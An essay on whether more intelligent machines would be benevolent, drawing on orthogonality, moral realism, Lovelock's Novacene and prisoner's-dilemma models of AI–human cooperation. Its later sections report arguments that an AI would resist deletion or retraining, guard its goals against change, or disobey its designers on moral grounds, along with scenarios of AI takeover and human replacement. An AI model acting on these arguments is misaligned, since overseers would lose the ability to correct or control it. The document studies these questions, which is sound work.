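# Will More Intelligent Machines Act for the Common Good, and Are Humans and Machines Already Inseparable?

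## The three claims and the terms they need

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes human thought. People disagree about how these machines will behave as they improve. Some expect a machine more intelligent than any person to be kinder than people are and to repair harm that people have done; their usual example is climate change. Others answer that being good at reaching goals doesn't guarantee having good ones. A third group rejects the question, arguing that people already think, work and run their societies through machines, so asking what "they" will do to "us" treats one thing as two.

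The dispute mixes three claims: that more intelligent machines will be better disposed towards others, that they will solve problems people have caused, and that people and machines are already inseparable. Any one of these can be true while the other two are false. Suppose a fishing town replaces its harbour software with a far more intelligent system. The system might care about the townspeople but fail to save the fish, because boats from other ports keep coming and nothing can stop them. The town could still unplug it. Or the system might care about nobody, but work out quotas that let the stocks recover because its owner wants the largest catch over thirty years. The town could still go back to pencil and paper. Or the town might rely on the system to run the ice plant, the radios and the navigation, so that no boat can leave without it, while the stocks keep shrinking and the system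 cares about nobody.

So a machine that restores a fishery has given no evidence about its motives, and a town that cannot manage without a machine has not thereby made it kind. ("Inseparable" can also mean something stronger than the town's practical dependence. Defenders of the extended mind hold that tools outside the head can be parts of a person's thinking.)

### Intelligence and goals

In *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) looked for what the many existing definitions have in common. The shared features they found were an agent dealing with its surroundings, a goal at which it can succeed or fail, and an ability to adapt when the goal or the surroundings change. They summarized these as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Learning and understanding count because they help an agent succeed.

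In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) means nearly the same thing by "intelligence": skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to achieve ends. He distinguishes this from rationality in any richer sense, and uses a character from Derek Parfit to show why. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures, except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be a superb planner, and forecasting what a powerful system will do requires knowing how well it plans, whether or not a philosopher would call it rational.

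In everyday speech, "intelligent" can also suggest "wise", and nobody would call a person with vile aims wise. With that meaning, more intelligent machines will have better aims by definition, but nobody knows whether the machines that companies are building are intelligent in that sense. The narrow meaning leaves open whether more intelligent machines will have better aims. Bostrom's answer is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

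A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with something else. Filing a tax return is an instrumental goal for nearly everyone who does it, because they file to avoid the trouble that would follow if they didn't. The same goal can be final for one agent and instrumental for another. Most people want to stay alive for its own sake, but a machine whose only final goal was to count the grains of sand on a beach would want to keep running only so that it could continue counting. An observer might be unable to tell which kind of goal this was until the machine had finished counting.

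### Benevolent, useful or obedient

Benevolence means caring about the welfare of others for its own sake, so their welfare must be one of a benevolent agent's final goals. A useful agent does things that benefit somebody, for whatever reason. An obedient agent does what the person in charge tells it to.

People can show usefulness, obedience or concern for the common good without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Common Good* imagines a Supreme Court justice who rules consistently only to collect her pay. She is useful, but not out of concern for anyone. The same entry describes Elliot Richardson, the US Attorney General who resigned when President Nixon ordered him to fire the special prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. An official who wanted only to obey would have fired the prosecutor, because obedience serves the aims of whoever gives the orders,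 whether those aims are good or bad.

A benevolent machine may refuse a harmful order, as Richardson did, but it may also refuse a sound one if it is mistaken about what is good for people. Someone who doubts its judgement therefore has a reason to prefer an obedient machine. Benevolence does not guarantee usefulness either, since even a kind doctor can prescribe the wrong drug.

A machine's motive can matter even when it behaves well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the same issue in people by describing a "private society", in which nobody cares about anything beyond their own life and circle. People there become judges for the high salaries and do their duties because they monitor one another. The practical problem is that incentives do not cover every case. Richardson's career incentives, for example, favoured complying. Similarly, a machine that behaves well only as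 a means to something else could pass for a benevolent one for as long as good behaviour served that end.

Philosophers in this tradition also object for a reason that does not depend on results. A parent who feeds a child only to avoid a fine has failed the child, even if the child eats well. It is much less clear that this objection applies to machines, because it depends on a relationship that obliges people to care about one another. Believers in inseparability and their critics disagree partly about whether a machine can have such a relationship.

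The common good is what benefits the members of a community together, including those with no power to insist on it. Courts, clean air and public roads are standard examples. It differs from total welfare, which can rise while some members lose everything, and from what economists call public goods, which nobody can be excluded from and which one person can enjoy without leaving less for others. It is also wider than loyalty. A machine sincerely devoted to its owner would be benevolent towards that person, but might do great damage to everyone else on the owner's behalf.

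### The prisoner's dilemma and the shared lake

Some harms happen even though nobody wants them and nobody has made a mistake. The simplest model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation around 1950. In the story that gives the game its name, two prisoners in separate cells must each choose whether to inform on the other. The political scientist Robert Axelrod uses a version with money in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. Each player either cooperates or defects without knowing what the other will do.

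| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get $3, the other gets $3 | You get $0, the other gets $5 |
| **You defect** | You get $5, the other gets $0 | You get $1, the other gets $1 |

Defecting brings a player $5 instead of $3 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other player defects. Since defecting pays more either way, both players defect, and each gets $1 when each could have had $3. Together, the pair get $6 from mutual cooperation, $5 when one exploits the other, and $2 from mutual defection.

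On the standard analysis, greater intelligence does not help here. Each player needs to know only their own payoffs, and a more intelligent player would reach the same conclusion from the same table. The players do not have to be selfish either, because the payoffs can stand for any goals, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out. Two machines, each wholly devoted to the people of a different town, could end up in the bottom right corner of the table just as two criminals would. Repeated play can change the outcome. Axelrod found that egoists who expect to keep meeting can sustain cooperation without altruism, so steady cooperation is poor evidence of benevolence.

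A social dilemma is a situation, with two parties or with millions, in which each gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if all do. A shared fishery is the classic case. *Social Priors* (2026) uses one from GovSim, a simulation that tests whether AI agents can keep a common resource going. Five fishers share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. Every month they choose their catches simultaneously, and the fish they leave then double, up to the limit. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) notes that taking half the fish from the same lake when it is full lets it refill. Each fisher can therefore catch 10 tons a month, or 120 tons over the simulation's twelve months. If they empty the lake in the first month, each gets only 20 tons in total.

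If one fisher takes 20 tons while the other four keep to 10, the total catch is 60, and the 40 tons left in the water grow to 80. For the lake to fill again, the five can take only 30 tons the next month, which is 6 tons each instead of 10 if they share equally. The greedy fisher has gained 10 tons and lost 4, while the others have each lost 4 and gained nothing. Every ton taken beyond the limit reduces the group's catch the next month by two tons, and the person who took it bears a fifth of that loss, or 0.4 tons. Someone who owned the whole lake would bear all of it and so would not take the extra fish. All five fishers can work this out, and once the others are overfishing, holding back looks even worse, because someone else will catch the fish that one person spares.

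The economist H. Scott Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced most of what people call depletion or overexploitation in fisheries to the sea being common property. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) follows the idea from Gordon to Garrett Hardin's 1968 account of the commons, and then to experiments by Elinor Ostrom and colleagues on how institutions affect what people take. Real fisheries still show this pattern. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) now classes 37.6% of the stocks it assesses as overfished, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). Manuel Barange, who directs the FAO's fisheries division, accepts that illegal fishing is a problem but calls insufficient management the biggest one.

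The match with the two-person game is imperfect because defecting is not always best. When one more person's restraint would be just enough to save the resource, that person does better by holding back. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this probably doesn't help much in practice, since people seldom know when they are at that point. Often they could learn it only from effects that appear after they have acted, and the entry gives carbon emissions as an example.

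Some shortages are not dilemmas, because no agreement could resolve them. In one variant of the lake in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, each of the five agents needs 7 tons of fish a round, 35 in all, but the lake's capacity falls until it can sustain a catch of only 28. No agreement about fishing can then feed all five. They need food from somewhere else or fewer agents to feed, and an invention might help them more than an agreement would.

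### How a language model comes to behave as it does

Much of the present argument concerns language models, AI systems trained first to predict text and then to act as assistants or agents. A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by programmers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that an algorithm adjusts the strengths of these connections when the network makes mistakes, to improve its performance.

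In pretraining, the first stage, the network takes in a passage up to some point and gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every next fragment of a word). The algorithm compares these probabilities with the word that actually follows and calculates a penalty, usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the right word. The penalty is about 0.7 when that probability is one half and about 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. The algorithm then adjusts the network's connections slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says in its system card *Claude Fable 5* that the training data for one of them came from public information on the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. To predict such material well, a network has to learn grammar, facts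 and a good deal about how people argue, comfort and deceive one another, because all of these affect which word comes next.

A model that has only been pretrained will continue a threat as readily as a letter of condolence. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers usually start by having people or other models write good replies to sample requests, and the model learns to predict those replies. The model then writes two replies to the same request, a rater picks the better one, and a second network learns to predict the raters' choices. The developers adjust the model so that its replies score higher with that second network. Reward training suits tasks where a program can check the result. The model attempts a mathematics problem or programming task many times, and the algorithm makes whatever the model did in the successful attempts more likely.

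All this training acts on what the model produces. Raters can see whether a reply is courteous, correct and does what the user asked, but not why the model wrote it. A model that cared about people and a model that had only learned that caring replies score well could get the same ratings. When a program does the checking, a model can score as well by exploiting a flaw in the check as by solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Whether today's models have final goals at all, in Bostrom's sense, is unsettled.

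Their abilities are easier to establish, and in some fields they already exceed those of human experts. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in testing before their November release, the models solved two open problems in black hole physics and, in 30 hours, put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. This lead does not extend to every field. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version placed it well below the company's own researchers and engineers at AI research.

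## The case that greater intelligence brings better values

Machines already beat human experts at some kinds of physics and mathematics, and they might one day beat them at ethics too. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", and working out what is worth doing is surely one of those domains. In his best-known example, a superintelligence has the single final goal of making paperclips and turns all the matter it can reach, including people, into paperclips. Many readers doubt that anything could be so intelligent without realizing that the project was not worth it. Several arguments support that doubt, and if one fails, the others can still hold.

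### Thinking about one's own goals

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) claim that the standard argument for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that such an AI could have almost any goal. Together these seem to show that AI could wipe people out. Müller and Cannon accept each premise by itself, but they find the first plausible only for general intelligence, meaning the human kind and more of it, and the second only for instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding means to a given end.

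They illustrate this with an imaginary, far more capable version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Today's game-playing programs deal only with the board, so they threaten nobody. To become dangerous, the improved program would have to notice things beyond the board, such as that it can't win if somebody switches it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Yet people who fear such a machine assume it will never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Müller and Cannon call this limit on what the machine can think arbitrary. An adult playing chess with a small child can see that crushing the child isn't the point, and the machine would need the same ability to see beyond the game to become a threat.

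Put positively, their argument is this:

1. A superintelligence exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest.
2. Ethics, including the question of which goals are worth having, is one of those domains.
3. People can reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the revision.
4. So a superintelligence could do the same, and do it better.

Müller and Cannon do not go much further than this. They say that a person brought up to care only about paperclips could think it over and change, and they see no reason why a superintelligence couldn't. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, and Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, summarize a stronger conclusion, that a superintelligence *would* see that killing everyone for paperclips is wrong and drop the goal. Both reject it because a machine would judge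 any new goal by the goal it already had. The third premise isn't enough to support the stronger conclusion, since people revise their goals only sometimes.

Someone could block the argument by denying that any goal is better than any other, which would leave the machine nothing to discover. Müller and Cannon point out that someone who does so can call human extinction bad only by their own ethics, and cannot discuss the matter with a person whose ethics make it good. They think the standard argument fails, but they still want people to study the danger because so much is at stake.

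### Learning from other people

Müller and Cannon's machine arrives at ethics by reflection. The philosopher Peter Railton thinks sensitivity to ethics might develop much earlier, as part of learning.

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, starts with infants. A baby who waited for proof before trusting her own eyes would learn nothing, because the proof would have to come through her eyes. She has to trust the people around her in the same way and let experience correct her. To predict what they will do, she must also work out what they want and believe, even where it differs from what she wants and believes herself. Children who are better at this tend to get on better with their peers. In their second year, children will try to help a stranger finish a task, without encouragement or reward. By three or four, children in a range of cultures resist an adult's rule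 if they think it harmful or unfair, and give that as their reason. Railton infers that people learn about right and wrong largely with the same general abilities that they use to learn about everything else. His argument then goes:

1. Solving open-ended problems depends heavily on learning from others and working with them.
2. This requires an agent to see others' aims from their point of view, to trust them by default and to keep agreements.
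3. Sensitivity to harm and unfairness draws on the same abilities.
4. So a system with high general intelligence will probably have that sensitivity, and nobody could easily remove it without damaging the intelligence.

Railton offers this link as a hypothesis. His evidence from adults includes psychopaths, who tend to have poor attention and impulse control and to misjudge bad consequences for themselves as well as for others, despite their reputation for cold efficiency. Clever manipulators are a harder case, because some do very well. Railton replies that exploiting a community is easier than building one. In trust games, people with manipulative personalities are more likely to play the selfish strategy that economists call rational, but no known human community mostly plays that way. He asks readers to imagine two groups of self-driving cars, one that pools its driving data and one in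 which each car keeps its data for its own advantage, and to compare how much each group would learn.

This works better as an explanation of how a species might become intelligent than as a prediction of what a machine will do. A machine doesn't have to build a community of knowledge from scratch, because people have already built one, and the machine could exploit it as human manipulators do. The psychopath's poor attention may also be specific to human brains.

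Railton's 2022 Uehiro Lectures were chiefly about the partly intelligent systems that people already use, according to Kiener in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022*. In the second lecture, Railton asked whether the learning methods that had succeeded at games and translation could also teach a system to spot moral issues (*2022 Annual Uehiro Lectures in Practical Ethics*), which is a more modest hope than a superintelligence that is good by nature.

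### Moral truth and the motive to follow it

The third argument depends on there being moral truths to find. Dung, who credits it to earlier work by Häggström, sets it out roughly as follows:

1. Some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Philosophers call this view moral realism.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act right necessarily has some motive to do it. This is moral internalism.
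4. So a superintelligence would necessarily have some motive to do what is right.

In *Against Coercion*, the philosopher Maria Sekatskaya (2026) explains the appeal of the first two premises by comparing ethics with mathematics. A human, an AI and an extraterrestrial who prove a theorem correctly will all reach the same result. If moral truths are real in the same way, a machine has a decent chance of agreeing with people about them.

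The third premise is more contentious. Kant thought that greater rationality brought both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it, whereas Hume thought that no belief could move anyone without a desire. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65% of the specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are, accepted or leaned towards realism. Only 41% favoured internalism, while 45% favoured its opposite. The argument needs both realism and internalism to be true. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% of these specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

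Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the third premise, such as that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Even the full premise implies only that moral judgements provide *some* motive. A man can think he ought to visit a sick friend, feel some pull to go, and still stay at home. Dung adds that internalism may show only that a machine unmoved by ethics isn't making genuine moral judgements.

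### Understanding pain from the inside

In *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?*, David Pearce argues that fully understanding another's suffering includes knowing what it feels like, and that anyone who knew this would care. He considers the objection that sociopaths know their victims suffer and don't care. He replies that sociopaths know that someone is in pain but not what the pain is like, so they miss an objective feature of the world. Pearce thinks ordinary people miss much of it too.

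Pearce argues that a "full-spectrum" superintelligence would not wantonly hurt anyone because it would, by definition, understand every sentient being's feelings as well as it understood physics. He holds that fully understanding a pain means feeling it as one's own, and that nobody who feels another's pain in that way can wantonly inflict it. His model for this kind of understanding is mirror-touch synaesthesia, a condition in which people who see somebody being touched feel the touch on their own bodies.

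Pearce uses "intelligence" to mean far more than the ability to achieve goals. He accepts that an unfeeling computer could be enormously powerful and might fill the universe with misery without understanding what it was doing. He also thinks that a conventional digital computer could never have the understanding he describes. So even if his argument is sound, it gives no reason to expect good values from the machines that companies are now building. The second premise is also doubtful. G Gordon Worley III, commenting on the essay, objected that people may understand others by reusing the mental processes with which they understand themselves, whereas a machine might predict a person's pain perfectly without feeling anything.

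### The widening of moral concern

An older version of the view appeals to history. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that reasoning had helped to extend human concern from kin and tribe to strangers and then to animals. Someone who has to justify their conduct to a group is unlikely to persuade it with "because it suits me". Once they grant that their own interests count no more than a neighbour's, they will struggle to find a reason for limiting their concern to their own community. Sekatskaya cites Singer and the philosopher Daniel Dennett when she suggests that moral concern could extend even to digital life.

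Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds a related view. *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him as writing that basic intuitions about fairness and cooperation "are cumulative in a way that our more destructive impulses often aren't". The same page reports that he estimates a 10–25% chance of a civilization-level catastrophe, so he doesn't conclude that AI is safe.

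In 2007, the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall applied the idea to machines, suggesting that they might be more moral than people. As partial evidence, he cited the strong tendency of people with higher IQs to commit fewer crimes. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, reply that the explanation may lie in human minds and societies, which machines don't share. They also suspect wishful thinking, since people like intelligence and so expect it to come with other things they like, such as honesty. Singer's history is similarly limited as evidence about machines, because the people whose concern widened already cared about somebody, and an agent that starts out caring about nobody has no concern to widen.

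Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people warning about AI, believed in 1997 that a superintelligence would be moral, but he later gave up this view. He reconstructs his reasoning in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. He thought that if life has no meaning, no choice matters, so that possibility can be ignored when making decisions. If life does have a meaning, people have failed to find it and need a superintelligence to do so. He therefore took anyone who objected that the machine would wipe out humanity to be claiming either that this was the right thing to do or that nothing was. He later saw that he had assumed, without noticing, that any mind able to work out what it should do would be bound by it. This is a strong form of the internalist premise.

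In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he traces the change to some time after 2002, when he was trying to write a science fiction story involving a mindless physical effect that forced events towards a particular outcome. He compared the effect with human intelligence and natural selection, and came to see all three as processes that narrow the range of possible futures. A machine could do this with a model of which actions lead to which outcomes and any ranking of those outcomes. He concluded that his earlier design would have pointlessly destroyed humanity.

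Müller and Cannon could answer that Yudkowsky has merely switched from one sense of "intelligence" to the other. He more or less agrees, saying that talk of the wisdom needed to judge between goals doesn't translate into terms of steering the future. But pointing out the switch wouldn't protect anyone from such a machine. To be reassured, people would need a reason to think that nobody can build a machine that steers the world superbly without evaluating which goals it ought to pursue.

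### Impartial benevolence and human survival

If a machine did discover the moral truth and act on it, humans might lose a privilege, as some group did at each step in Singer's history. Pearce says that the superintelligence he envisions would not be friendly to humans in particular. He doubts that it would want "omnivorous killer apes" like us to continue in our present form, and imagines it rebuilding each person's matter into a "blissful smart angel". Müller and Cannon allow that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they don't advocate this view and note that extinction might not involve harming anyone. Dung remarks that if extinction were best, we probably ought not to resist.

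Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, explains one argument for this conclusion in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). Total utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being, no matter whose it is. If AIs can feel, and can get more happiness than people from the same energy, then under this theory the energy should go to them. Hendrycks describes a paper in which Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise that would give such AIs 99.99% of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01%.

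Hendrycks thinks this matters now because some people who build AI would accept the replacement of humanity. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom he cites, guesses that roughly one AI professional in ten would accept human extinction because they think AI will be morally better than people, and that about one in twenty would accept it because they think AI will be fitter to survive. Critch's figures don't come from a survey. Hendrycks also names senior AI company staff with ties to effective altruism, a movement he considers close to utilitarianism. He admits that perhaps none of them would endorse extinction, but fears they would accept a risk of it for the sake of a vastly happier future. He has firmer evidence about the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they are more likely than people to answer moral questions correctly.

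Some effective altruists objected in a forum discussion, *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*. One pointed out that a utilitarian can want humans to survive and stay in control, since AIs might have no well-being or be miserable. The commenter also complained that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as a refutation, although slave owners would also have found the conclusions of impartiality unwelcome. Hendrycks prefers a theory that weights concern for others by how closely connected they are. According to a reply in the thread, the paper presenting that theory gives a family dog about 75% of the moral weight of all strangers from different cultures combined.

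Muehlhauser and Helm find problems with other moral theories too. An all-powerful machine whose only goal was to minimize human suffering would probably kill everyone painlessly, and one whose goal was to satisfy human desires might rewire people to want only to lie on the ground. People reject these theories because the results appall them. An optimist can say that a real superintelligence would reject them too, but the reason for trusting the machine was that its moral judgement would be better than ours, so we can't assume it would share our reaction. Anyone who plans to overrule the machine whenever its conclusions go against humanity isn't relying on its moral insight.

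The designers of a future AI might not be able to overrule it. Sekatskaya argues that if moral realism is true and the AI is a genuine moral agent, it should follow the true values whether or not its designers like them. Where its instructions conflict with those values, it will be "morally obligated to disobey our demands". She expects one conflict to concern the AI's own status, because designers tell it to regard itself as a tool. She also thinks that a free agent can recognize an obligation and break it, so even a machine that knew the true values might do wrong. Its designers, not knowing those values themselves, would have trouble telling a principled refusal from a fault.

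## The case that intelligent machines would need people and gain by cooperating

A machine that cared about nobody might still protect people if it needed them. James Lovelock, the British scientist who proposed the Gaia hypothesis, argued in his book *Novacene* (2019) that intelligent machines would need living things, people included, to keep the planet cool. Other writers argue that machines would gain more by trading with people than by fighting them. Both arguments rely only on self-interest, so they apply even if a machine never discovers moral truths or ignores them.

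### Lovelock's warming sun

Lovelock says the sun's output has risen by a fifth in 3.5 billion years and is still rising. In an excerpt from the book in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), he estimates that living things have perhaps several hundred million years left. He argues that the heat would also destroy "cyborgs", his word for intelligent beings made entirely of engineered materials. Their parts might tolerate 200°C, but an ocean planet would become unliveable long before it got that hot. Lovelock's *Gaia's Fever* explains that if the sea surface reached the 40s °C, it would release so much heat-trapping water vapour that the warming would sustain itself. He puts the limit for any kind of life at an average temperature of 47°C, compared with about 15°C today.

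According to the Gaia hypothesis, living things and their surroundings form one system that keeps the Earth fit for life. Plants on land and in the sea help cool the planet by taking carbon dioxide out of the air, and some of the carbon ends up in chalk and limestone. Lovelock concludes that machines wanting to survive would find this cooling system already running and would protect it. He argues that they would be "obliged to join us" in keeping the planet cool, and eager to keep humans as collaborators.

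Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson built Daisyworld, a simulated planet with a brightening sun, to show how living things could control a climate without intending to. Black daisies absorb heat, so they spread while the planet is cold, and they warm it. As it warms, white daisies, which reflect heat, take over and cool it. *Our Cyborg Progeny*, a review of *Novacene* in the London Review of Books, reports that Watson later doubted that every planet with life regulates itself. Complex life may be able to evolve only where the climate stays stable, in which case people would find themselves on a stable planet whether or not life had made it so. If Watson is right, machines have less reason to rely on living things to regulate the climate.

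A danger hundreds of millions of years away is also a weak reason to look after anyone now. Lovelock says that such a span might seem infinite to a machine. Centauri Dreams' *The Long Afternoon of Earth* (2024) describes research suggesting that land plants could survive until the oceans begin to boil away or the planet enters a runaway greenhouse, so the cooling system may not need help for a very long time. Lovelock's more urgent reason is the risk of accidents. An asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption could cripple the living things that remove carbon dioxide, and a planet that was already warm would then have less margin, so a cautious machine would want that margin now.

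### People as plants

Lovelock does not expect people to be the machines' equals. He thinks the machines would think and act about 10,000 times faster than people, which is roughly how much faster people are than plants. In BBC Science Focus' *James Lovelock*, a 2019 interview, he finds this comparison reassuring because people like plants. When somebody asked him how such a fast being could be interested in such a slow one, he thought of asking why people visit Kew Gardens, London's botanical gardens. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he adds that cyborg scientists may well exhibit live humans, and that people will be no more in charge than a pet dog is.

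Gardeners at Kew keep samples of a species, prune them, and pull up whatever grows in the wrong place. A machine that treated people the same way could keep a few thousand in excellent health and have no need for the rest. This would preserve humanity without serving the common good, which includes the people it did not keep.

The machines may not need even those few thousand. Plants and algae do the cooling, and the reviewer in the London Review of Books sees no clear reason why people would have to help. Lovelock told the BBC that people contribute "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level", but he expects the machines to be thousands of times more intelligent than people. A machine that wanted a cool planet might also notice that people are warming it by burning coal.

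Intelligent machines might not need plants either. Lovelock grants that they could put up mirrors to reflect sunlight. Euronews (2019) describes another possibility he raises, in which machines replace green plants with ones that generate electricity and trees that bear batteries, and the oxygen people breathe runs down. Tom Chivers, who reviewed Lovelock's book for UnHerd, asks what would stop such powerful beings from removing the atmosphere or turning the whole Earth into processors.

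The best reply is that none of this cooling equipment exists yet. Early machines would depend on the present climate, and wrecking a working cooling system before testing its replacement would be reckless. Lovelock makes only this limited claim when he writes that the machines will need us "initially at least". He expects organic Gaia to die eventually, and doubts that the machines will grieve for us. His argument gives machines a reason to cooperate with us only until somebody builds the mirrors.

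### When repeated dealings keep the peace

Machines might have reasons to cooperate unrelated to the climate. In a single round of Axelrod's prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting, getting $5 instead of $3 if the other player cooperates and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects. But players who keep meeting can punish each other in later rounds, which can give them a reason to cooperate.

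Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It lies between 0 and 1, and is lower for a player who is impatient or who doubts that there will be a next round. Suppose the other player cooperates until someone defects, and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates gets

3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*).

A player who defects straight away gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which comes to

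5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both totals by (1 − *w*) shows that cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, or

*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a weight of 0.9, cooperation is worth $30 and defection $14. At 0.3, cooperation is worth about $4.30 and defection about $5.40. Permanent defection is the harshest punishment available in this game, so no threat can keep both players cooperating in every round if the weight is below 0.5. Above 0.5, cooperation is possible but not certain, because two players who each expect the other to defect forever will both defect.

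This calculation assumes that a fight is equally bad for both sides. A machine likely to win a fight would get more than $1 when both defect. If it gets *p*, its threshold becomes 2/(5 − *p*). If *w* is the chance of another round, the last column below gives the average number of rounds the machine must expect for cooperation to be worthwhile.

| Machine's payoff when both defect | Lowest weight that sustains cooperation | Average number of rounds |
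|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.50 | 2 |
| $2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| $2.50 | 0.80 | 5 |
| $2.90 | 0.95 | 21 |
| $3 | None below 1 | No number is enough |

If the machine earns $3 a round without cooperation, it does better by taking $5 once and $3 in every later round than by cooperating for $3 from the start, however patient it is. The people still have a threshold of 0.5 and would be glad to cooperate, but threatening to stop would no longer deter the machine.

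Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, made this objection without the arithmetic. They considered whether intelligence might lead to good behaviour because it benefits the machine, because cooperative habits last, or because the machine comes to value people for their own sake. They thought none of these was likely to be enough unless designers worked to produce good behaviour. LessWrong's *Benevolence*, an encyclopedia entry that Fox helped to write, says that good behaviour is useful to a machine only while people are roughly as powerful as it is, since a much more intelligent machine won't care about their rewards and punishments. It grants that people sometimes start helping others for their own advantage and end up caring about them. But a powerful machine would have reason to prevent that change in itself, because with new goals it would stop pursuing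 its present ones.

A machine that still needed people could also work to stop needing them. *Instrumental Convergence*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that a superintelligence would prefer plans that leave few relevant decisions to other agents, because such plans are more likely to succeed. In the table's terms, it would try to raise its payoff from a fight.

Lincoln Cannon (2010; not the Cannon who wrote with Müller) wrote *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* in response to a talk by Fox, who had used people's treatment of horses to show how little kindness self-interest produces. Cannon replied that the animal rights movement has been gaining influence. He also doubted that a machine could go on winning wars or making money if it destroyed the conditions it needed to do so, and he thought a machine too inflexible to notice this might not count as superintelligent. He suspected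 that the evolutionary pressures that pushed humans towards benevolence would also act on machines, so a hostile superintelligence might not last.

The animal rights movement doesn't help a case built on self-interest, because horses can't reward the campaigners. Cannon's point about money is better, since a machine cannot get rich without trading partners, but those partners could be other machines. Evolutionary pressure has the same problem, because machines that had to get along with one another might cooperate very well and still leave people out. Even if a hostile machine eventually collapsed, that wouldn't help people much if it had got rid of them a century earlier. Cannon himself agrees with Fox that designers should build benevolence in and not wait for it to appear.

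### Contracts with machines

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, say they think trade could keep the peace even with a machine that has different goals from ours and greater abilities. Under present law, an AI system is its owner's property. If its goals differ from the owner's, the owner has strong reason to delete or retrain it, which gives it strong reason to resist. Threatening it with punishment would do little to deter it, because it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

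They model this situation as a prisoner's dilemma with larger payoffs. If people and AI leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, so nobody can punish a successful one later.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A treaty against attacking would be useless, since no court would survive an attack to enforce it. But a court could enforce a trade of computing time for a vaccine, and later trades too. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has made more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. A right not to be deleted would work less well by itself. It only transfers value from people to machines, so people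 would be tempted to withdraw it, and the machines would know that.

The figure of 1,667 assumes that a trade far in the future counts as much as one today. If later trades count for less, attacking can be the better choice however many trades are possible, although Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would generally just raise the number of trades needed. If each trade counts for 0.999 of the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is less than attacking yields. Cooperating is better only if that fraction exceeds 0.9994. A machine that made thousands of trades a day would hardly discount from one to the next, so this condition is easier to meet than it looks.

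Trust also matters, because mutual attack remains a stable outcome even when trade is worth more. If all future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should choose to trade only if it is at least 50% sure the other won't attack first. If trade is worth 14,000, being 10% sure is enough.

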